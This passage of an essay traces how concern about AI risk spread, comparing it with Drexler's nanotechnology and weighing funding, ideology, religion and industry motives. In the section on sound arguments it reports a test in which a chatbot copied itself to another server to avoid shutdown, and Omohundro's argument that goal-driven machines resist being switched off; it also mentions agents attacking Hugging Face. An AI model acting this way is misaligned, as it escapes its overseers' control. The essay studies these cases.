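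AI's early advocates wrote for the public first, even more than Drexler did. He had published a scientific paper before *Engines of Creation*, whereas the Singularity Institute ran public conferences for years before it produced many peer-reviewed papers. If early popular writing were enough to hold back a field, AI risk should have done worse than nanotechnology.

The popular writing may still have done some harm. The Singularity Institute stayed small for more than a decade, and most AI researchers ignored it, much as one would expect if Muehlhauser's explanation is right. The harm could have been real even if later advantages outweighed it.

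The advocates could be rude as well. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the researchers at conferences on artificial general intelligence struck him as ordinary, and their views were closer to his than those of most of the profession. The tone had changed by January 2015, when the Puerto Rico conference produced its mild open letter. But neural networks had also improved sharply by then, so the change in tone may explain only a little of the advocates' better reception.

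### What AI researchers said in 2009

AI researchers had already examined the advocates' claims once. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI asked it to consider the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning and robotics, but nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute.

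Horvitz explained his reasons in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He thought technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture, a comparison Rees had also made. He also felt that AI scientists would eventually have to make some sort of statement because of "the rising voice of the technorati". So the publicity that Muehlhauser later suspected of harming young fields had helped this field get a hearing.

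After months of e-mails and calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where a 1975 conference of biologists on the risks of recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) had led to safety guidelines. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these subjects suggested telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely, and turning their attention to problems researchers could act on sooner.

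But the panel's members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better, separate its possible forms and study how likely and how dangerous each one was. Salamon and her colleagues were trying to do something similar at the time.

Two other subgroups dealt with nearer-term problems. One discussed privacy, machines that could explain their reasoning, and the risk that criminals or hostile governments would use AI to learn about people and then attack them in secret. It recommended working on defences before any such attack happened. The other discussed who should pay when an autonomous system causes unexpected harm, and how living with machines that display feelings they do not have would affect people.

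This list of nearer problems has aged well. The reassurance about superintelligence was weaker, because Horvitz and Selman published no probabilities and hardly any argument for it. They mentioned that AI scientists found the pace of progress "somewhat disappointing". In 2009 that was a reason to think superintelligence was far off, but it doesn't show whether people could control it.

At least one member, David McAllester, disagreed. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a conversation with him in a 2009 blog post, *The Singularity*. McAllester thought computers could out-think people within a couple of decades and certainly would eventually. He expected computers that people could easily talk to, and later a computer that repeatedly improved itself. Fortnow thought that neither would lead to a singularity, because people are "more than Turing machines". Tom Mitchell of Carnegie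 Mellon University told the *Times* that the meeting had changed his mind too, in his case about privacy. He now wanted to speak out about how much data organisations collect on people's lives.

The panel did some boundary work against AI's advocates, since it invited none of them and proposed to tell the public that their fears were unlikely to come true. But this was mild compared with the cryobiologists' exclusion of cryonicists. Six members presented the findings that July at a large AI conference in Pasadena, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Three years later the panel's report reappeared as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), in the same academic collection as Muehlhauser and Salamon's case for an intelligence explosion.

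AI researchers also had less to lose by being polite to early advocates. Drexler and the chemists both claimed the word "nanotechnology", and from 2000 they disagreed about what a large federal programme should pay for. AI researchers had used the name "artificial intelligence" since 1956, and the Singularity Institute was not competing for their grants.

### What was different

Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, returned to the subject about five years later in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that the panel had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist and saw no need to act urgently. Many researchers had since changed their minds, he said, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. As recently as 2005, he noted, a self-driving car from Stanford had driven "blind". He also mentioned deep learning, which he said nobody had predicted, and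 commercial investment on a scale new to the field.

Selman said new technology had changed researchers' minds, and his reasons did not include any argument by Bostrom or Yudkowsky. He proposed "Friendly AI by design" as a solution and credited it to Stuart Russell, but the term "Friendly AI" came from Yudkowsky.

| | Molecular nanotechnology | Advanced AI and its risks |
|---|---|---|
| Popular work | *Engines of Creation*, 1986 | Vinge's column, 1983, and essay, 1993; Yudkowsky's essays from the 1990s |
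| Technical work by advocates | A paper in 1981, a book in 1992 | Little before 2012 |
| Review by established scientists | National Academy of Sciences, 2006: could not settle feasibility, recommended experiments | AAAI panel, 2009: sceptical, recommended research |
| Best-known scientist to take an interest | Smalley, who became an opponent | Russell, who became a supporter |
| University base | None of its own; Drexler joined Bostrom's institute in 2011 | Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 |
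| Money | Foresight Institute's revenue in 2013: $814,135 | One grant to OpenAI in 2017: $30 million |
| Commercial reason to build | Weak until an assembler can make something | Strong, because partial successes sell |
| Technology by October 2026 | No assembler | General-purpose AI systems on sale to the public |

The success of neural networks is the most obvious difference, but it cannot fully explain the outcome, because some of the support came before it. Martin had paid for Bostrom's institute, Thiel had backed the Singularity Institute, and DeepMind had found its first investor before the breakthrough of 2012. Without these patrons, worried researchers and donors might have found few people to talk to when AI began to work.

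Russell and Smalley were both established scientists who took an outsider's ideas seriously, but Russell became an advocate and Smalley a critic. Russell's textbook already taught students to build machines that pursue a given objective as well as possible, so he could study the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective with the tools he had. In 2016 he founded a centre at Berkeley to do so. Chemists who wanted to help Drexler had no comparable starting point. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that he knew of no technical research agenda for making nanotechnology safe like the ones that existed for AI.

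Drexler said this while the funder Open Philanthropy was considering his field. Its *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) uses the name he then preferred for making large objects to a design exact down to the atom. Nick Beckstead, who wrote it, had worked with Drexler at Bostrom's institute. He thought the technology could make new weapons cheap and quick to produce, but he found no agreement on whether anyone could build it. The National Academy of Sciences had identified no specific mistake in Drexler's calculations, but thought nobody could yet predict how fast or how accurately such systems would work. Britain's Royal Society had been dismissive, though it gave the subject only two pages.

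Beckstead also heard two explanations for the slow progress. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about feasibility, which discouraged people from trying, while the physicist Richard Jones thought the main reason was that the science was hard. They could both be right, because it takes experiments to show that such machines are feasible, and few people will pay for the experiments without some sign that they are. Jones estimated that $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. AI avoided this funding problem because companies paid for its experiments for their own reasons.

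This review is the closest thing to a fair comparison of the two causes. Drexler's field had the same possible donor as AI, a sympathetic reviewer and support from the same Oxford institute. Beckstead concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk, and most of the people he interviewed thought dangerous versions were far off. A year later, Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority. Both fields had good connections, so the evidence about feasibility and timing probably mattered a good deal. The comparison is imperfect because Karnofsky's closest technical advisers were friends who worked on AI, and nobody could prove in 2016 that transformative AI was near either.

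The other differences look less important on their own. Oxford's name helped Bostrom, but it did not revive molecular manufacturing when Drexler arrived there. Large donations came late. In 2013 the Foresight Institute's revenue was not very far below what Bostrom's institute received from its biggest funder, and the gap widened only after 2014, when AI had visibly improved.

Commercial interest is harder to rule out as an explanation. A program that recognises faces can earn money even if it will never design a better program, but an incomplete molecular assembler produces nothing. Companies did find uses for other kinds of nanotechnology. Harper, a consultant, recalls in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* that serious discussion at the industry's events kept returning to components, standards and customers. But selling better coatings did not bring anyone closer to Drexler's factory,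 whereas sales of better chatbots paid for larger and more general models, roughly the direction AI's advocates had feared.

### What others have learned from nanotechnology

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley drew different lessons from the same history in a 2023 commentary on AI in *Nature Nanotechnology*, which they summarised for The Conversation. They focused on how governments and scientists had handled mainstream nanotechnology. In the early 2000s it faced public protests, and extremists bombed researchers. Maynard and Dudley think it thrived partly because its leaders worked with many people outside the field, including activists, teachers and social scientists. Governments and companies agreed on standards and studied the risks to health and the environment.

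Maynard and Dudley thought AI was repeating a mistake that nanotechnology had avoided. The White House was consulting the heads of AI companies, and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. Maynard and Dudley's recommendation to include people who do not know how a model works is sensible, because those people can often see how it will affect their jobs or their children.

But the account is rosier than what Maynard wrote at the time. He had helped lead the federal work on nanotechnology's health risks, and in 2008 he co-wrote *Late lessons from early warnings for nanotechnology*, another commentary in the same journal. Its lead author, Hansen, complained that "stakeholders and the public are not being fully engaged", and Maynard said "we are not there yet". Things may have improved afterwards. *From Nano to Quantum*, an article on the ethics of quantum technology, also treats nanotechnology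 as a field that drew in campaigners and the public, which quantum technology has not yet done. But nobody has shown that nanotechnology would have done worse without their involvement.

In a 2017 article for the World Economic Forum, a Greenpeace campaigner regretted the time his side had spent worrying about "the 'ology'" instead of working out which products were dangerous. "We probably lost ten years because of this," he said. AI covers at least as many different products as nanotechnology, so the same thing could happen again.

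Open Philanthropy's review reports that many scholars of responsible innovation regard the dispute between Drexler and Smalley as a warning against concentrating on technology in the distant future. That is nearly the opposite of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky recommended. Their warning is good advice if the distant technology never arrives, but some of what looked distant in AI in 2009 arrived within fifteen years.

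A more recent essay, *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, examines how a technology can survive when its publicity proves wrong. The writer studied nanotechnology at university and initially sided with Drexler. The tiny robots were never built, but chemists learned to make quantum dots, which improve the colours of television screens, and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Manufacturers could drop the word "nano" and keep selling the products. The American programme could also wait for results, since it spent about $45 billion of public money over a quarter of a century.

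The writer doubts that AI could manage this so easily, because the idea of a thinking machine is in the field's name and companies sell conversation with the machine. AI also has far more funding, most of it private, so prices could fall violently if investors stopped believing in human-level AI. The point about money is good, but the argument about the name is less convincing. Companies already sell translation and image recognition without calling them thinking machines, and they could do the same with programs that write software.

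Globeistan's *Techno-pipe dreams*, a reprinted article, goes further and treats nanotechnology as a reason to distrust Silicon Valley's promises about AI. The resemblance between Bill Joy's fears in 2000 and today's warnings is weak evidence for this, because people can test existing AI systems to learn what AI will do next, while there was never an assembler to test.

### Drexler on AI

Drexler himself later turned from nanotechnology to AI. He argued for AI services without goals of their own in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and has continued to do so in a series of online essays, *AI Prospects*.

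One of Drexler's main claims is that AI research will speed up as people use AI tools to build better AI tools. Good and Yudkowsky instead imagined an intelligence explosion in which a machine redesigns itself. On Drexler's account, progress could become very fast without any single machine improving itself and so pulling ahead of everyone. Damien Sullivan had said something similar in 1998 about computer chips.

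Drexler also thinks people misjudge AI because every intelligent creature they have met evolved. Evolution favored animals that tried to survive, so we expect intelligence to come with a drive to survive. But developers select AI systems for doing tasks well, and a system can be very good at a task without wanting anything. He therefore suggests dividing large projects into limited tasks and arranging the work so that people do not have to trust any one system.

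This does not fully answer Omohundro, whose chess robot had a reason to resist being switched off even without an evolved fear of death. Drexler's argument works best if developers avoid giving machines long projects to pursue on their own, and he has written little about when customers will want machines to do this. Companies have already built agents, and the systems that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were agents. Their existence shows that developers will not adopt a safer design just because it is available, though it does not refute Drexler's claim that agents are unnecessary.

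Drexler had done something similar in nanotechnology when he gave up free-roaming replicators for a desktop factory. In both fields he proposed a controllable tool in place of a machine that acts on its own. He proposed the factory too late to undo the fear that the idea of replicators had caused. He made his case for AI tools before the most capable systems existed, so developers could still use it.

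Eric Drexler has a poor record of predicting when technologies will arrive. In 1995 he reportedly expected assemblers, revived cryonics patients and uploaded minds by 2026. He did better in 1986, when he predicted a worldwide hypertext system within about a decade. His recent essays mostly avoid dates, so readers have to judge the designs he proposes on their merits.

### What two cases can show

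Advocates in both fields courted the public early and insulted established scientists, but only Drexler's field stayed small. So these habits do not doom a field by themselves. They may still do harm, though, and Drexler might have done better with more tact.

It is much harder to say what made the difference. In AI's case, the technology worked, an eminent scientist from a neighbouring field joined, a university provided a base, donors gave more and companies had reasons to build the technology. These five factors could be present or absent in 32 combinations, and the two histories cover only two. To isolate the effect of the donors, for example, one would need a field that resembled AI risk in everything else but had no rich supporters.

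The five differences also depend on each other. Better technology attracted companies and probably made it easier for scientists to join and donors to give. The two movements were also connected. Yudkowsky and his co-founders planned their institute around a Foresight gathering, Drexler moved to Bostrom's institute, and Muehlhauser studied nanotechnology's failure so that AI's funders could avoid repeating it. If AI's advocates did better partly because they had watched nanotechnology's, comparing the two groups will overstate the importance of their other advantages.

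Muehlhauser's other cases help a little to explain the difference. Bioethics grew quickly on about $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, and by 1984 about 84% did. Philosophers and theologians had taken over the subject largely because doctors neglected it. Similarly, the researchers best placed to study superintelligence mostly left it to outsiders until about 2014. American environmentalism grew mainly through small donors and volunteers, so a field does not always need a few rich patrons.

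These cases make some explanations more plausible, but Muehlhauser chose them partly because they resembled AI, and he skimmed many of the sources. The best-supported claim is that working technology probably explains most of the growth in concern about AI after 2012. Selman gave it as his main reason, and Drexler's field did not take off despite having many of the same supporters. Working technology explains much less about why people who became concerned turned to Bostrom and Yudkowsky's ideas rather than someone else's.

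## Competing explanations of why the ideas spread

Supporters of Bostrom and Yudkowsky say people turned to them because they were right. Critics point to the money and organisation behind the ideas, the transhumanist groups the ideas came from, an old religious pattern, or the interests of companies that sell AI. Several of these explanations could be true at once. An idea can be both true and well funded, and a company can profit from a warning that somebody else wrote decades earlier.

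### Sound arguments and later events

Early writers described some AI failures before any machine could produce them. Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. If AI systems later behaved this way, people had good reason to go back and read the writers who had expected it.

Hinton made this case to an audience by describing a chatbot that copied itself to another server during a test, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026). He concluded that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". The magazine checked the transcripts from Apollo Research, which ran the test, and found that a person had told the chatbot that it must advance renewable energy "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered. In the magazine's view, the chatbot cared about being shut down only because a human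 had told it to care.

Both readings are overstated. The instruction the magazine quotes is about energy, not survival, so the chatbot apparently treated staying in operation as a means to its goal, as Omohundro predicted a machine with a single fixed goal would. The test doesn't show that the chatbot wanted to live. It is also weak evidence of how chatbots behave in ordinary use, because people rarely give them such extreme instructions.

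The bigger problem for this explanation is that Thiel, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy had all given money by 2016, so tests of later chatbots cannot have persuaded them. Later events can help explain why Hinton and the public became worried after 2022, but the early donors had only the arguments and their own expectations about progress.

Critics of those arguments include Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), whose *AI going rogue?* reviews the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI. They want people to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how institutions use AI, since any future outcome will depend on that. This is a fair complaint about writers who move from "possible" to "likely" without saying how, though an unstated assumption can still be true.

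If the ideas had spread because people checked them, we would expect checking to be common in the field. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Nine of the ten did discuss remaining risks or uncertainties. The sample is small enough that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the coding alone. The papers are also recent technical work, not the old arguments about superintelligence, but they suggest that a claim's acceptance within the field is poor evidence that anyone has verified it.

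### Organised field-building

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, gives the fullest account of how the community recruits and keeps its members. It treats effective altruists, longtermists (who give great weight to the distant future) and people who study existential risk as one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the five researchers worked together, described the project as a way to evaluate the community's claims by understanding the culture that produced them.

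Their method was to examine four kinds of activity through which the community develops its ideas and passes them on:

- **Online community-building.** Web forums and career advisers help newcomers find reading, jobs and each other.
- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, which gives the worry numbers that others can cite.
- **Research papers.** These turn moral concerns into technical problems that people can work on.
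- **Prize competitions.** Organisers pay people, including outsiders, to work on questions the community has chosen.

The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the forums. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. At each step the community supplies the reading and much of the advice. The student may well be right about AI, but would rarely hear from a well-informed person who disagreed.

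Money made it easier for the ideas to spread. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave grants to many of the community's organisations, researchers and media projects. The fund dissolved within a year, after his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt, yet Ahmed and her colleagues found the community "still going strong". The community therefore did not depend on his money, though it had other donors.

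Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related point that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. The field grew up largely outside universities, and Ahmed's account explains how that was possible, but it explains less well why this field succeeded. The study deliberately left out other communities, so it cannot show that AI safety recruited people more actively than other fields. Drexler's supporters also had conferences, prizes and loyal donors, but most chemists ignored them.

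In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separately AI safety researchers work from AI ethics researchers, who study present concerns such as bias and accountability. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. To study collaboration, they kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

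Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. Their other percentages imply that for every collaboration between a safety author and an ethics author, there are about 2.8 between two safety authors and 2.1 between two ethics authors, which makes 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83%. The separation is real, because the share would have been about half if these authors had chosen partners at random.

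But the three percentages are consistent only if one excludes everyone whose papers matched keywords from both lists. There were 2,328 such authors, or 51% of the network, so the 83.1% describes only the two ends of the field. Some of these mixed authors may have done little more than use a word from the other list, but it is still misleading to say, as Roytburg and Miller do, that over four-fifths of all collaborations are between authors who work exclusively on one side.

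Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between the camps depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the share was still 52.9% with the labels shuffled at random, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels, which is better evidence of distance between the camps.

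Either organised field-building or ordinary specialisation could produce this pattern. A fair test would compare safety and ethics with two other neighbouring subjects, such as privacy and fairness, whose researchers share more funders and career networks.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or from about 35 papers a year to nearly 1,300, and overtook the share on ethics. This growth fits the field-building account, but it also came just as language models improved and companies began to sell them.

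Checking whether money or research came first could help separate these causes. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post, finds that the two almost never arrived together. In AI governance, funding ran ahead of publications, as one would expect if donors had created the field. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, scientific attention was about 37 times what one would expect from roughly $1 million in grants. That seems to count against the field-building account, although AI companies pay many interpretability researchers directly, and their salaries would not be counted as grants.

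### Ideological descent and the charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the ideas to an older source, a group of movements they call "TESCREAL". Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google after a dispute over a paper on language models, and Torres is a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect people to create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Cosmism is close to the Extropians' hopes for space and posthuman minds, and "Rationalism" means the community around LessWrong. Torres and Gebru came up with the term while Torres was editing a series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*.

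On its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced, they argue that the values behind this goal come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Early eugenicists wanted to control who had children. Gebru and Torres see transhumanism as part of a second wave that hoped to improve people with new technology, and they argue that racism, ableism and similar attitudes persisted. They also object that nobody can properly test a system for safety if its purpose is undefined, which engineers could accept regardless of where the goal came from.

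Evidence for the genealogy includes Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society and Good's proposal for specially bred geniuses. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic" pressures among the risks, meaning the possibility that civilisation would suffer because less intellectually gifted people had more children. He thought evolution was too slow for this to matter before technology made it irrelevant. *Superintelligence* also discusses selecting embryos for intelligence.

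Critics have given more attention to Bostrom's 1996 e-mail, which contained a racial slur and a claim about the intelligence of Black people. Torres discussed it in *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig on 23 January 2023, two weeks after Bostrom's apology. Torres wrote that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, the result would be almost indistinguishable from what the old eugenicists had wanted. In the apology, Bostrom repudiated the e-mail but left it to others to debate whether genes play any part in differences between groups. Many readers thought he should have rejected the claim about intelligence as plainly as the slur.

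The e-mail is evidence about Bostrom's views as a young man and about the people with whom he felt able to share them. It is much weaker evidence about why people came to fear AI, since hardly anyone who read *Superintelligence* knew of it. The 2002 paper supports the genealogy better, because Bostrom published it as scholarly work and later researchers built on it.

The usual objection is that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Good's argument about machines that design better machines contains no claim about human races, and it would be just as strong or weak if a eugenicist had thought of it first. This is a good objection to using the genealogy to refute a factual claim. It is weaker when applied to value judgements, such as the view of humanity's potential behind Bostrom's definition of existential risk, and it is reasonable to ask where he got that view. The genealogy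 also shows that people who met through the same transhumanist groups did not reach their conclusions independently.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, grants that the label "TESCREAL" has some use because an outsider could find it helpful to have a name for what Silicon Valley's factions share. Brennan compares Silicon Valley to a democracy whose parties quarrel but agree about elections. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen, who according to Truthdig once called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, thinks delay will lead to deaths. Both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future.

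Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of these beliefs as if they accepted all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. This objection is partly unfair to the paper. The organisation Globaia notes in its summary for general readers that the claim is about the ideologies driving the race to AGI, not about what each person believes. But the more loosely Gebru and Torres connect the ideas to individuals, the harder it is to show that eugenics caused anybody to worry about AI.

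Silva and Oduro looked for traces of the ideology in published research. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers they identified mentioned race, and none named Black communities. They attribute this to the field's intellectual roots. However, they had told a language model to put each paper in only one category. They defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper mainly about racial harm would therefore count as ethics, so the definitions partly explain why so few safety papers mention race. Silva and Oduro did state in advance which results would contradict their theory, and they found that safety policies at two companies, NVIDIA and Cohere, do cover discrimination.

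People can also rank extinction above discrimination for simpler reasons. Tegmark has said that other problems will not matter if everyone is dead. Someone who thinks extinction is likely and near can agree without holding any view about eugenics. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes another criticism from AI ethics researchers, that rich people worry about extinction because it is one of the few AI harms that would affect them. This explains the ranking as well as eugenics does, and it does not depend on where the ideas came from.

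The ideological account is weakest at explaining people outside the lineage. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes back to Wiener's 1960 warning and treats the fear of domination by machines as inherent in how people think about AI. Neither Wiener nor Turing was an Extropian. Gebru and Torres can explain much about who founded the institutes and what future they hoped for, but much less about the basic worry.

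### Apocalypse, religious and secular

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the predictions of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. Both describe a flawed world, a coming transformation, and a new life for people in purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new body would be a machine or a computer simulation. Geraci also spent time among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, and argued that such promises helped win prestige and money for research.

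Others have continued this line of thought. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes a "techno-utopian dream" in which technology frees the mind from a mortal body. Schwarz (2025), in *Conjuring the End*, finds a story of destruction and rebirth among the technology elite, citing a newspaper article in which Thiel praised *apokálypsis*, the Greek word for revelation. But this does not show that Thiel funded the Singularity Institute for religious reasons.

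The comparison with religion fits some writers much better than others. Kurzweil promised a kind of immortality. Good, a statistician, was mainly interested in costs and design, and his papers contain little, if anything, about purified bodies. A religious pattern might explain why the singularity attracted devoted followers, but not why Good thought of an intelligence explosion. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, applies the same method to the critics, arguing that their complaints about millenarianism (belief in a coming perfect age) echo theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. Such an ancestry is no more reason to dismiss their opponents' ideas than to dismiss the critics' own.

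*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 Palladium essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, gives a secular explanation. He thinks Christian millenarianism only loosely resembles modern fears of technology, because believers expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia rather than machines to destroy civilisation. He dates the modern pattern to the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations expected the end to come from radioactive fallout, overpopulation, pollution or nuclear winter.

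In Landau-Taylor's account, intellectuals first describe a danger that would be catastrophic if it became extreme enough. Some of them then loosen their assumptions and publish a vivid scenario set only a decade or two ahead. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the scenario and drop the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years, most people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

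AI fits much of this. *AI 2027*, a popular scenario published in 2025, needed an added note explaining that 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI in its forecasts, and that the median dates ran from 2028 to 2032. AI also fits the religious comparison better than Landau-Taylor's other cases do, because it comes with a possible paradise, which predictions about overpopulation did not. He describes Yudkowsky as expecting either extermination or, if people solve the problem of the machine's goals, a permanent utopia.

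A long list of failed predictions is a reason for caution but a poor guide to whether the next one will fail. Some of the dangers shrank because people took them seriously. Landau-Taylor himself writes that rich countries forced industry to clean up its waste and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Also, if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be around to write such an essay. Bostrom and his colleagues called this bias the anthropic shadow. Landau-Taylor thinks people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and he doesn't claim that the pattern refutes the case about AI.

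### The interests of the industry

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who promise superhuman AI and people who fear it both advertise its power. A company that warns its product might end the world also tells investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The warning may distract regulators from bad working conditions, pollution and other harms that would cost the company money to fix. It also suggests that only the company's own experts can manage the danger.

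Ball adds that the companies could draw on a long history of stories about intelligent machines, and that politicians and journalists are poorly equipped to question technologists. He thinks the real dispute is over how companies frame the subject, not probabilities. He also suspects the leading figures have come to believe their own myth.

Companies may have amplified an existing idea because it suited them. This is a stronger explanation than the claim that the industry invented the idea, which it cannot have done because the idea is older than the companies. Ball concedes that the warnings are not new. Amplification helps to explain why they received so much attention after 2023, when the heads of the leading companies signed a statement about extinction.

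Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for warnings from people who want the industry shut down. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and a company that followed their advice would have to abandon its most valuable work. Their book may still have helped to advertise AI, but that is not why they wrote it.

The explanation also risks fitting whatever companies do. Baum had worried that they might promote doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation, while Bender and Hanna accuse them of promoting belief in it. Both strategies make commercial sense, so anyone who blames commercial interest has to say in advance when a company would choose each. Executives might, for example, stress the danger when they raise money and play it down when a government proposes costly rules. Ball suspects that they are sincere,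 which makes the account more plausible but also means that evidence of sincerity no longer counts against it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations mostly answer different parts of the question, so it is possible to combine them. Transhumanist groups could have brought the first people together, donors could have given them careers, and companies could have made them famous, all while the arguments were partly right. But they do lead to different expectations:

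| Explanation | What it explains best | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments | Late converts with no ties to the movement | People changed their minds before they had examined the arguments or the evidence |
| Field-building | Jobs, institutes and policy posts | Research grew just as fast where no donor had paid for it |
| Ideological descent | Who founded the institutes and what they hoped for | People from other backgrounds held the same views and priorities |
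| Apocalyptic pattern | Vivid scenarios and public excitement | Interest followed technical results and ignored the stories |
| Industry interest | Attention to company warnings after 2023 | Executives gave the same warnings in private when these hurt the business |

Archives would be most useful for establishing people's motives. The missing early messages from the Extropians' mailing list might show whether members came for immortality and then learned to fear AI, or the other way round. Lawsuits have released some of the e-mails between technology executives, such as Altman's to Musk. Messages between colleagues who had no need to persuade each other would be a better test of whether executives believed what they told the public.

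Researchers could also count citations, as Toumey did for nanotechnology, to check whether the machine-learning researchers who took up safety after 2014 cited Bostrom and Yudkowsky, cited only each other, or cited nobody from the earlier discussion. Forum archives allow finer measurements. *From Paperclips to Bombs* classifies LessWrong posts by whether they treat AI risk as abstract or tangible, and compares the periods before and after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the community's concerns followed events, the balance between the two kinds of post should have shifted soon after the new models appeared.

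Interviews should include people who heard the arguments and then left the community. Nearly all the existing testimony comes from those who stayed or became prominent critics, so it cannot show whether the people who left had found a flaw in the arguments, disliked the people in the community or just needed a better-paid job. A large survey of AI researchers could also record when they first took the risk seriously and what they had read by then. If those who had never met a transhumanist or taken a grant were about as worried as the rest, ideology and field-building would explain less of the spread.

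The collapse of the Future Fund was close to a natural experiment, because its grants stopped for reasons unrelated to AI. However, the fund's parent company went bankrupt in November 2022, the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so researchers cannot use overall trends to separate the effect of lost funding from that of the surge in public interest. They could instead compare groups that had relied on the fund with similar groups that had other donors. If field-building was the main reason the ideas spread, the groups that lost their grants should have shrunk or changed subject, despite the growing public interest in AI.
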